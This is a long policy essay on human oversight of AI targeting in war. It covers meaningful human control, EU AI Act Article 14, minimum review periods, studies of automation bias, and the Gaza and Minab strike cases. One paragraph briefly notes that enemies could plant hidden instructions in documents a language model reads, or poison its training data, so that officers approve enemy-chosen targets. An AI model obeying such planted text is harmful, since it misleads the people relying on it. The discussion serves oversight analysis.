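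Armed forces that use AI for targeting usually say that their officers are in the loop. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in that war, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Such statements leave open how much time and information the person making the decision has.

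Much of the decision may also be made before the officer sees anything. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022) treats a military decision as the output of a long process that AI can shape at every step. Suppose software searches images of 10,000 vehicles and shows an officer the 50 most likely missile launchers. She can reject all 50, but if the software left a refugee convoy beside one of them off her map, she cannot take it into account. An inspector should therefore examine what the system filters out as well as what it recommends.

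Keeping a person in the loop is not always safer. Küsters and Conradie give the example of a car that causes a pile-up because its emergency brake waits for the driver's approval. A norm that simply required a person in the loop would be too weak for a targeting cell that handles hundreds of recommendations an hour, and too strict for a system that has seconds to stop a missile.

### Meaningful human control

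Meaningful human control is a standard for the quality of a person's role, whatever their position. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing, and Küsters and Conradie adopt both.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons. Suppose an army wants to attack a house because enemy officers direct troops from it. If the officers leave and a family moves in, the reason for the attack is gone, and the system should stop recommending it. Software that kept recommending the attack because the house's phone traffic still resembled an old pattern would fail the condition, even if an officer approved the attack.

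The tracing condition requires at least one identifiable person who understands the system well enough to be morally responsible for its use. A commander who knows that the software often confuses farm lorries with launchers at night, and uses it then anyway, can fairly be held responsible for the result. If the army has told him only that the software is "99 per cent accurate", he is still formally responsible, but he lacks the knowledge that would make holding him responsible fair.

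An officer can approve a target without having the control these conditions require. An enemy could hide instructions in a document that a language model reads, tamper with the model's training data or feed false signals to a sensor. The officer might then approve a target that the enemy had in effect chosen. An air defence system that fires without approval for each target may still meet both conditions if a commander who understands it has limited it to incoming missiles.

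Küsters and Conradie go further and hold that humans have meaningful control only if the outcome matches the relevant human values, whatever the process. This would be hard to apply as a legal test, because the enemy can deceive a careful officer into approving the wrong target, and a careless officer can get lucky. Nobody could certify control in advance if it depended on how each attack turned out. A binding norm should instead require specific arrangements, and treat repeated errors as evidence that the arrangements are not working.

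To turn the idea into engineering requirements, Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, draw on the work of a NATO research group. Both work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, though their paper is not British policy. They list six dimensions of control, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the available courses of action
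- the ability to change the system's behaviour
- time to decide and act
- an accurate understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system's state and the quality of its information
- the ability to predict what the system will do

For each dimension, the paper gives a sample requirement with a placeholder. One would require a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. Each project must replace the placeholder with a measurable figure and an acceptance test. An inspector can test "at least four minutes, for a trained officer, with this display", but not a word like "meaningful". A project under pressure could still choose a convenient number, so someone outside it should approve the figure.

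The European Defence Agency's work is less demanding on this point. An annex to its TAID white paper describes the property of being open to intervention by "a human or another external agent", wording that another computer program could satisfy. The FCAS Forum, which discusses the ethics of a European programme for a new combat aircraft, is clearer that the controller must be human. It calls for people in or on the loop at the most important points of the design, though that leaves open which points those are.

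Balis and O'Neill, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, argue that insisting on meaningful human control is no longer adequate, because AI is spreading through so many command tasks, and changing so fast, that more oversight of the technology will not prevent accidental or deliberate misuse. They are right that giving an officer a button to refuse an attack will not stop one who intends to attack civilians. Requiring separate approval every time software sorts messages or plans a fuel delivery would also be pointless. But these are reasons to concentrate human attention on decisions that can lead to an attack, and those decisions still need human control.

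### How Article 14 of the AI Act compares

Article 14 of the AI Act is the closest thing in EU law to a definition of human oversight, but it does not apply to purely military systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them. The website SAIG explains that the organisation using such a system must then assign competent and trained staff to oversee it.

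Under the version adopted in 2024, the design must enable these people to do five things. The first four, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, are to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for faults, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The fifth, which activeMind.legal reproduces, is to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar means, so that it halts in a safe state.

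Most of these requirements would suit a targeting system. The duties to understand and interpret serve the tracing condition, because nobody can answer for a system they cannot understand. The power to reverse an output serves the tracking condition, because it lets a person bring the result back into line with the reasons for acting. The stop button is less useful. It can halt a program that produces target lists, but it cannot recall a missile, and switching off an air defence battery during an attack would not result in a safe state.

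Article 14 also has two gaps that matter more in war than in an office. First, it requires only that people remain aware of automation bias, but an officer can know about the bias and still defer too readily to the system. Second, it sets no minimum time for decisions, so a system could have clear explanations and a stop button and still leave its operator ten seconds for each decision.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. No one may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, according to the text on the website of the data protection firm DATUREX. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where it considers this requirement disproportionate. From December 2027, a stadium that used face recognition to spot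 banned fans could need two people to confirm a match before turning someone away, but the Act does not require an army to confirm a match before using it to kill someone.

A military norm could borrow the two-person rule for attacks on identified individuals, with two officers checking each match separately. If each officer misses one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about one in 25. If they look at the same blurred picture, or the second officer can see that the first has approved it, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check will add much less. An inspector could test for this by giving both officers known false matches and counting how often both miss the same one.

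### Training against automation bias

Küsters and Conradie want a binding EU regulation that would, among other measures, require training with structured practice in resisting automation bias. They say such training can reduce the bias, but they do not describe a course or set a standard for passing one. They also want recommendations written by language models to avoid wording and formats that encourage people to defer.

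The European Defence Agency's TAID white paper recommends training people individually and in teams, often enough to keep their skills. It also recommends modelling what happens when a person is the main backup for the machine, including when that person is tired or bored, when communications fail and during a cyberattack. The paper warns against relying solely on people as the last safeguard when technology fails, which suggests that a trained officer cannot make up for a badly designed system.

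The European Defence Agency's *Human Factors Case Study Annex* (2025), which accompanies the white paper, suggests what operators need to learn, using the example of an attack drone that can complete its approach without a radio link. Operators should know which weather and terrain make the software perform worse, and when civilians or friendly troops make it unsafe to switch on the autonomous mode. They also need to know whether a drone that loses its target will search for the same one again or select another. They need new training with each new version of the software, since it may behave differently.

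A certificate would show an inspector only that an officer had attended a course. A better test would be to hide false recommendations in an ordinary exercise and count how many the officer rejected. These should include errors the system actually makes, such as marking farm lorries as launchers, and the officer should not know which exercises contain false recommendations.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that an officer catches at least 90 per cent of such errors, the army would need her to catch 29 hidden errors without a miss, by the same calculation as for tests of the software itself. If one recommendation in ten were false, she would have to review 290 recommendations, which would take about 24 hours at five minutes each. An army could save time by pooling the results of a whole unit, but the average might then hide one officer who approved everything.

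The inspector must also count how many correct recommendations the officer rejected. Otherwise the officer could pass by rejecting every recommendation, which would protect civilians from the software but make it useless to the army.

### Authority to refuse

Küsters and Conradie hold that meaningful human control requires a person to be able to influence the outcome. This implies that the person must have the authority to refuse, although they do not list it as a separate requirement. The rewards for speed that they criticise give officers little reason to use that authority.

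For the right of refusal to be effective, the officer should be able to reject a recommendation without a superior's permission and without proving it wrong, because doubt about whether a target is military is reason enough not to attack. Her commander may have better information and may overrule her, but should then take the decision personally and record the reasons. Otherwise the army could pass the same recommendation from one officer to the next until somebody approved it.

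Officers also need protection after something goes wrong. The TAID white paper calls for a "just culture", an aviation term for one in which staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but still answer for recklessness. Without it, the operator becomes what Boardman and McNeish, borrowing from the researcher Madeleine Elish, call a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs a crash, she takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. The European Defence Agency's annex adds that an operator whose drone killed friendly troops might carry that burden for life, and that the organisation should share responsibility.

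An inspector could compare the number of recommendations an officer refused with the number of errors that testing would predict. If 5 per cent of a system's recommendations were wrong in testing, an officer who handled 400 would have seen about 20 wrong ones. If she refused none, she might have been approving automatically or afraid to refuse, or someone might already have removed the errors. The inspector would need to interview her to find out which. He should also check whether another officer approved any of a sample of refused recommendations, and whether promotion reports mention speed or volume. A high refusal rate would not prove good oversight, since it could also result from poor software.

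### A minimum review period

Training and authority achieve little if the officer has no time to use them. Küsters and Conradie propose a minimum review period before anyone may act on an AI-generated target recommendation, but they do not say how long it should be. They argue that in the targeting errors they examined, there was time for review but a lack of support for it.

Csernatoni makes a similar case about military doctrine. She wants armed forces to accept that some targeting must stay slow, and to treat the time a person needs to evaluate and override a recommendation as "a strategic asset". She defines meaningful judgement as reviewing how the system identified the target, assessing proportionality and deciding whether to strike. Specifying these tasks gives the pause a purpose, because an officer could otherwise let the time pass without evaluating the recommendation.

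Calling delay an "asset" needs some defence, because a pause can let a real target escape. Küsters and Conradie provide part of that defence when they observe that an attack on the wrong building wastes munitions, hardens opponents and reduces international support. Their reasoning is strongest for fixed targets such as bunkers, which will still be there in five minutes, so the army loses very little by checking them. A missile launcher that is about to move is a harder case, and the soldiers it is aimed at would not accept a blanket claim that slower is better.

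A minimum period would also remove one reason for haste. Time pressure makes people more likely to follow a faulty AI, and *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites an experiment in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of this. But people may not think carefully even without a deadline.

An army could set a minimum review time by experiment. It would give trained officers realistic target recommendations, some of them false, and measure how many errors they caught in different lengths of time. If officers caught 60 per cent of the errors in one minute, 85 per cent in four and 86 per cent in eight, four minutes would be a reasonable minimum for that system and that kind of target. These figures are invented, and the real ones would differ between a tank in open desert and an apartment block.

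The rule would also have to prevent obvious workarounds. An officer could open ten recommendations together, wait five minutes and approve them all, an average of 30 seconds each. The clock should run for one recommendation at a time and start only when the officer can see the evidence. If the situation changes during the pause, for example because a bus stops beside the target, she must review the recommendation again.

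To check compliance, an inspector could try to approve a recommendation before the minimum time has passed, to see whether the software blocks it, and then look at the recorded approval times. If nearly all approvals came within a second or two of the minimum, officers were probably waiting for the button to unlock. A wide spread, with longer times for targets in towns than in open country, would be better evidence that they actually reviewed the recommendations.

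### How many people a review period would take

The usual example of excessive speed is the American Maven Smart System. Küsters and Conradie cite a Guardian report that the goal for Maven by 2024 was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each person involved.

The goal comes from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how an American army corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. She wrote that army leaders "hope" to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. She also reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The 72 seconds is calculated by dividing the 72,000 seconds that 20 people work in an hour by 1,000 decisions, and is not a measurement of how long anyone spent on a target.

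The same arithmetic gives the cost of a review period:

people needed = decisions per hour × minutes per decision ÷ 60

With a minimum of five minutes per decision, making 1,000 decisions an hour would take at least 84 people (1,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 83.3). If the army kept its 20 people, they could make at most 240 decisions an hour (20 × 60 ÷ 5).

The last column of the table uses a rate from the war in Iran. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour.

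| Time per decision | People needed for 1,000 an hour | Decisions an hour by 20 people | People needed for 42 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 seconds | 20 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 34 | 600 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 84 | 240 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 120 | 7 |

At the pace of that first day, a five-minute review of every target struck would have occupied four people at a time. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, an average of about 14 an hour, which would have needed two reviewers.

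These figures understate the work because they leave out the recommendations that officers dismissed. If officers had rejected nine recommendations for every target they struck, they would have faced about 420 an hour on the first day and needed 35 reviewers. Recommendations also arrive in bursts, so a team sized for the average rate would soon have a backlog. Staff need breaks, and keeping 84 people on duty around the clock takes 252 people working eight-hour shifts. Requiring two separate reviews of each recommendation would double the number of staff needed.

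However, the army would not need to apply the minimum to dismissals, since rejecting a target does not kill a civilian. If half of the 1,000 decisions were dismissals at 72 seconds each and half were approvals at five minutes, the work would take 52 people. Officers who dismissed targets too quickly might miss an enemy launcher that later fired on their own troops, but the army already has a strong incentive to prevent such mistakes.

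A review period would give up only a small part of the speed that AI provides. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On that rough estimate, an hour's work on a target included less than two minutes of analysis. If an army used AI to gather the data and then gave an officer five minutes to examine it, the time for analysis would more than double and the work would still finish 55 minutes sooner.

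CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but the gains it reports are in speed and staffing, and it gives no error rates. The army should have to show that 72 seconds is enough. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* argues that the problem also exists in Ukraine, where there are already more targets than any operator can review and human safeguards therefore exist mostly in name. An army that cannot find enough reviewers should slow the flow of recommendations to match the people it has.

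### When there is no time for a pause

Some decisions must be made in less than 72 seconds. If radar detects a missile 60 kilometres from an air base, approaching at 1,500 metres per second, the base has 40 seconds to respond. A five-minute review would end more than four minutes after the missile hit.

Boardman and McNeish describe the alternative as prior control, in which people decide in advance where, when and against what the system may act, and what should make it stop. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* notes that automated air defences already work this way, completing an engagement without human intervention but only within narrow limits that a person has set. The commander judges a class of targets and a set of circumstances instead of each target. This requires more thought beforehand because nobody will be there to notice exceptions during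 an engagement.

For the air base, the limits might look like this.

| Limit | Possible setting | How an inspector could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A circle of 15 kilometres that is closed to civil aircraft | Simulate a missile that passes just outside the circle |
| Time | Two hours after a missile warning, unless an officer renews it | Let the period expire, then simulate another missile |
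| Target type | Objects descending towards the base at more than 600 metres per second | Simulate an airliner, which flies at about 250 metres per second |
| Number | Twelve interceptors before an officer must authorise more | Simulate a thirteenth missile |
| Stop conditions | A radar fault, or a civil aircraft inside the circle | Simulate each one during an attack |

In every test the system should hold its fire. The inspector should also ask the commander to explain the settings, because the tracing condition requires someone to understand them, not just accept what the manufacturer set. The inspector should check the target-type limit most closely. The launcher that shot down flight MH17 treated every aircraft it did not recognise as hostile, whereas a defence system should fire only at what positively matches a missile. Even a correct interception can drop debris on a town, so the commander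 must also consider what lies beneath the area.

The exception should depend on the time available, and the label "air defence" should not be enough to qualify. A slow attack drone flying at 50 metres per second and detected 30 kilometres away leaves ten minutes, long enough for an officer to check that it is not a light aircraft. If 60 arrived together, however, the commander would need 30 officers to give each drone a separate five-minute review before the first struck. The commander could instead switch to automatic fire within preset limits, and switch back when the wave was over.

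An exception for attacks is harder to justify. In the European Defence Agency's case study, a drone operator is trying to stop enemy armoured vehicles while jamming threatens her radio link. Both armies use similar equipment, so the software cannot tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones, and she keeps the autonomous mode off while the drone flies over her own troops. She then confirms the mode and the target, and a colleague checks that the vehicles are far from friendly forces. The video cuts out several hundred metres before impact, and from then on nobody can abort the attack. The agency concludes that people must exercise control beforehand, which it calls "human-before-the-loop".

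Her confirmation gives her real control because she has seen the vehicle and chosen it. How long that control lasts depends on what the drone may do next. If it may fly on for only 20 seconds, within a small area, and must crash harmlessly if it loses the vehicle, very little can change between her decision and the impact. But if it may search for a replacement, it becomes an autonomous weapon system choosing its own target, and her approval of the first vehicle does not cover the second. An inspector could test for this in a trial by cutting the link, hiding the original vehicle and driving a bus into view.

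Armies will be tempted to widen the exception by calling more targets urgent. Fully automatic fire should be allowed against a missile in flight, which will kill people within seconds unless something stops it, but not against a launcher just because it may drive away before the army can strike it. For the launcher, a norm could let a named commander shorten the review period for that one target, provided an officer still confirms what it is and looks for civilians nearby.

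## Evidence on whether human reviewers catch errors

Rules on human oversight assume that a reviewer with enough time, training and authority will notice when software is wrong. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of this assumption, mostly with civilian participants and always with invented targets. The wars in Gaza and Iran offer evidence from real attacks, but most of the records are secret.

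Reviewers can accept bad advice from a machine (automation bias) or reject good advice (algorithm aversion). In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this. The opposite mistake occurred in 2003, when two accidents with American Patriot air defence missiles killed three people after the automated system failed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

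### Experiments with civilians

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants looked at a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

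People's responses to the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least background changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with some background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them defer to it more. These figures are not error rates, because they include changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

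*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a harder task. Participants watched eight images flash past, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but its responses were in fact random.

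| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final accuracy when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

This experiment tested memory under uncertainty, and the researchers did not intend it to resemble real military procedure. Participants could not look at the evidence again, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was useless. Officers can face a similar problem when nobody can safely visit the site of an airstrike. More encouragingly, people who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies.

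The online experiment is also relevant to Küsters and Conradie's proposal to avoid wording that encourages deference. Participants reversed 68 per cent of their answers when a talking, humanlike robot disagreed, and 65 per cent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Less persuasive presentation may therefore help, but probably not much. The experiment did not test the fluent written arguments a language model can produce.

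### Cadets and serving officers

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The paper also reports rates of 3.9 and 9 per cent, but these appear to be shares of all the AI's recommendations, including the correct ones.

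The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. It counts 229 rejections of correct advice among the cadets, or 44 per cent of 516 trials, compared with 45 per cent among civilians. But only about half of the recommendations were correct, so 229 rejections would mean cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes trials in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, so it does not show how often cadets distrusted good advice.

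Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' better performance, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered for the survey, and they answered three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The statistical model included practice scores and AI background, but neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. An army therefore cannot assume that adding an AI course would reproduce the result.

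The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to how often civilians changed theirs. The cadets' caution makes sense if such descriptions are true, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. An officer who pays attention to test results can still be misled if the supplier exaggerates them.

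Advice can also influence moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose how to balance soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

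The study did not measure whether cadets catch errors, because there was no correct answer. It also had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, it is a reason for caution about software that recommends how to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, because an officer's answer may depend on which recommendation came last.

Most evidence from serving officers concerns their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, and operated under some human control and international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But an officer can express careful views in a survey and still approve a bad target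 at the end of a long shift. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers.

### Time pressure and very accurate systems

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 American adults whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system, and answered again. The system was right on 72 of 78 pairs, and the researchers told participants its accuracy.

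The system's help improved average accuracy at every speed, most of all when people had the least time. But assisted people were still less accurate than the system alone, and its wrong decisions made their answers worse. Hua and colleagues had run the experiment earlier with an easier set of faces and found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. Their result nevertheless agrees with the experiment on time limits that Gupta cites.

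More accurate software can make the remaining errors harder for reviewers to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

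*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) cites a review of more than 100 studies. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. When the AI was better than the people, adding a person tended to reduce performance. This suggests that an army whose software outperforms its human reviewers might do better without them.

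Overall accuracy gives equal weight to missing an enemy and killing a civilian. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations to attack, of which 50 are wrong. An officer catches 25 of the wrong ones but also rejects 95 correct ones. Overall accuracy falls from 95 to 88 per cent, but wrongful attacks fall from 50 to 25. Whether that is worth the 95 missed targets depends on what those targets could do. A reviewer who can only veto attacks may therefore protect civilians while lowering overall accuracy.

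### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known claims about human review in war concern Lavender, Israel's system for marking suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the magazine, the army had approved this use after checking a sample of Lavender's results and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time.

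The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it had no AI system that identified terrorists or predicted whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect", and attribute the way Lavender was used to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. But they make this point in a footnote that relies on a single Washington Post article.

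The existence of Lavender is not in dispute, but the 20-second and 90 per cent figures are claims from anonymous officers. Their account and the military's could both be partly true, since an army can require an independent examination that officers skip under pressure. Time-stamped approval records could resolve the disagreement, but the military has not published any.

If the figures are right, they are a strong argument against the procedure. An accuracy of 90 per cent would mean that about 3,700 of 37,000 people had been wrongly marked. Even a careful check that a target was male could not have found the wrongly marked men. A longer review would have been feasible, since five minutes for each of the 37,000 would have taken about 3,083 hours, or ten eight-hour days for 39 people. But the officers would also have needed evidence beyond the machine's output, and five minutes may be far too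 little to establish that someone belongs to an armed group.

There is less public evidence about how officers reviewed the buildings that Gospel recommended. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas its new system produced 100 in a day, half of which the military attacked. The military says a person checks Gospel's recommendations, but it has not published an error rate or the share of recommendations that its analysts reject.

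### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of the targeting is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report that draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation.

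The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The officials said the military's records still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. One intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

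Staff then entered the site into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes. According to the officials, some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

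| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have | Strong |
| The site was visibly a school | Commercial satellite images | Strong |
| The targeting records were out of date | Anonymous officials, consistent with the images | Probable |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Anonymous officials | Reported, but not open to outside checking |
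| Maven itself malfunctioned | None published | Palantir denies it |
| AI decided on its own to attack the school | None published | Unsupported |

Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ partly because they describe different stages. The classification of the site as military was years old, and nothing published attributes it to AI. Maven reportedly helped turn that record into a recommendation quickly. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) makes a similar distinction and cites the American commander as saying that people kept the final authority over attacks. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

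The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in July that nobody might ever be able to say what had happened. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, as quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold the investigation until after the elections but had not made a final decision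 on timing.

If the officials' account is correct, the failure at Minab appears to have been what psychologists call an error of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no warning. The staff seem to have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was current. Most experiments have instead studied errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and the aircraft experiments tested only these. Tests of reviewers should therefore include outdated records that trigger no alert.

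The strike also shows that adding more people does not always prevent errors. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part in the process, but they can all miss the same error if they rely on the same record. A five-minute pause would have achieved little if the officer's screen showed only the label "Revolutionary Guard", but it could have saved the school if the screen had also shown a recent picture of the playground.

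The Pentagon's civilian harm teams might have looked for such evidence, but the officials said that no member of these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, though not mandatory, and included mapping the civilian surroundings. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the teams. At Central Command, which carried out the strike, the team had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials also pointed to a decision not to involve the teams in planning and operations. It remains unclear whether a review would have raised doubts in time.

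### Whether AI targeting spares civilians

Supporters of AI targeting argue that greater precision will reduce civilian deaths. They can point to serious human mistakes that were not caused by trusting a machine too much, such as those of the Vincennes crew. Software is clearly better at some tasks. Hua and colleagues report that people typically make errors on 20 to 30 per cent of comparisons between unfamiliar faces, while leading face recognition systems do far better on high-quality images.

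AI might have prevented the Minab strike. After the attack, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. According to the Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This is one anonymous claim without figures, but the task suits software because a program could compare the date of every military label with recent images for thousands of sites overnight, which no team could do by hand.

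The evidence on the other side concerns how armies use the technology. A precise missile lands where the crew aims it, so it makes a wrong choice of target more deadly. The rules of attack also matter, because better identification would not by itself protect the neighbours of a correctly identified man. The officers who spoke to +972 said that the army had allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The military disputes that description of its policy.

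Greater speed can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If an army attacks 100 targets and 10 per cent are wrong, it makes 10 mistaken attacks. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army attack 400 targets, it makes 20. Supporters could reply that a faster campaign may end the war sooner and save lives overall. To test that, investigators would need figures for civilian deaths, per strike and in total, from similar operations with and without AI. Neither Israel nor the United States has published figures that allow this comparison. AI can plausibly identify some targets more accurately, but no one has shown that AI targeting has spared civilians.

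### Passing the checklist, and taking the blame

The Minab targeting process could have passed a simple oversight checklist, since people held the final authority and the site went through several stages of assessment. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why this can happen under Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor can easily confirm that a stop button exists, or that a reviewer attended training or was told about automation bias, but these checks don't establish that the reviewer would notice an error.

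Langer and colleagues propose testing reviewers directly by having them monitor a system for a set period and measuring whether they detect bad outputs and correct them properly. Such tests are expensive, require specialists, and may not apply to another system or setting. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after updates or staff changes. The researchers therefore suggest combining tests with checklists, for example by running a test when a checklist gives no clear answer. For targeting systems this seems too lenient, because a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong, so an army should test its reviewers even when every item on the checklist is met.

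Their paper is an argument and presents no new data. The claim that a nominal reviewer mainly serves to absorb blame also rests on argument, not new data. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean advertising a human role without showing that it has any effect. They quote Ben Green, a researcher on governments' use of algorithms, who argues that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. The law can encourage nominal review because some protections in the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to put a person somewhere in the process.

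This critique is related to the "moral crumple zone", but Minab fits that concept only in part, since no operator has publicly taken the blame. Palantir points to the data, which its contracts reportedly make primarily the government's responsibility, and the government has not accepted responsibility for the strike. Having many reviewers may have spread responsibility so widely that nobody has yet had to answer for the result. That is a reason to name the person who approves each target, but it would be unfair to hold that person responsible for a database error they were not shown.

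### Which oversight measures have evidence behind them

The experiments support some measures more than others, although most of them used civilians and simple tasks.

| Measure | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Let reviewers check the original evidence | A 2025 research review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that designs encouraging independent verification work best | Whether this holds for targeting under fire |
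| Allow more time | Time pressure increased reliance on AI in face matching | How many minutes a target needs |
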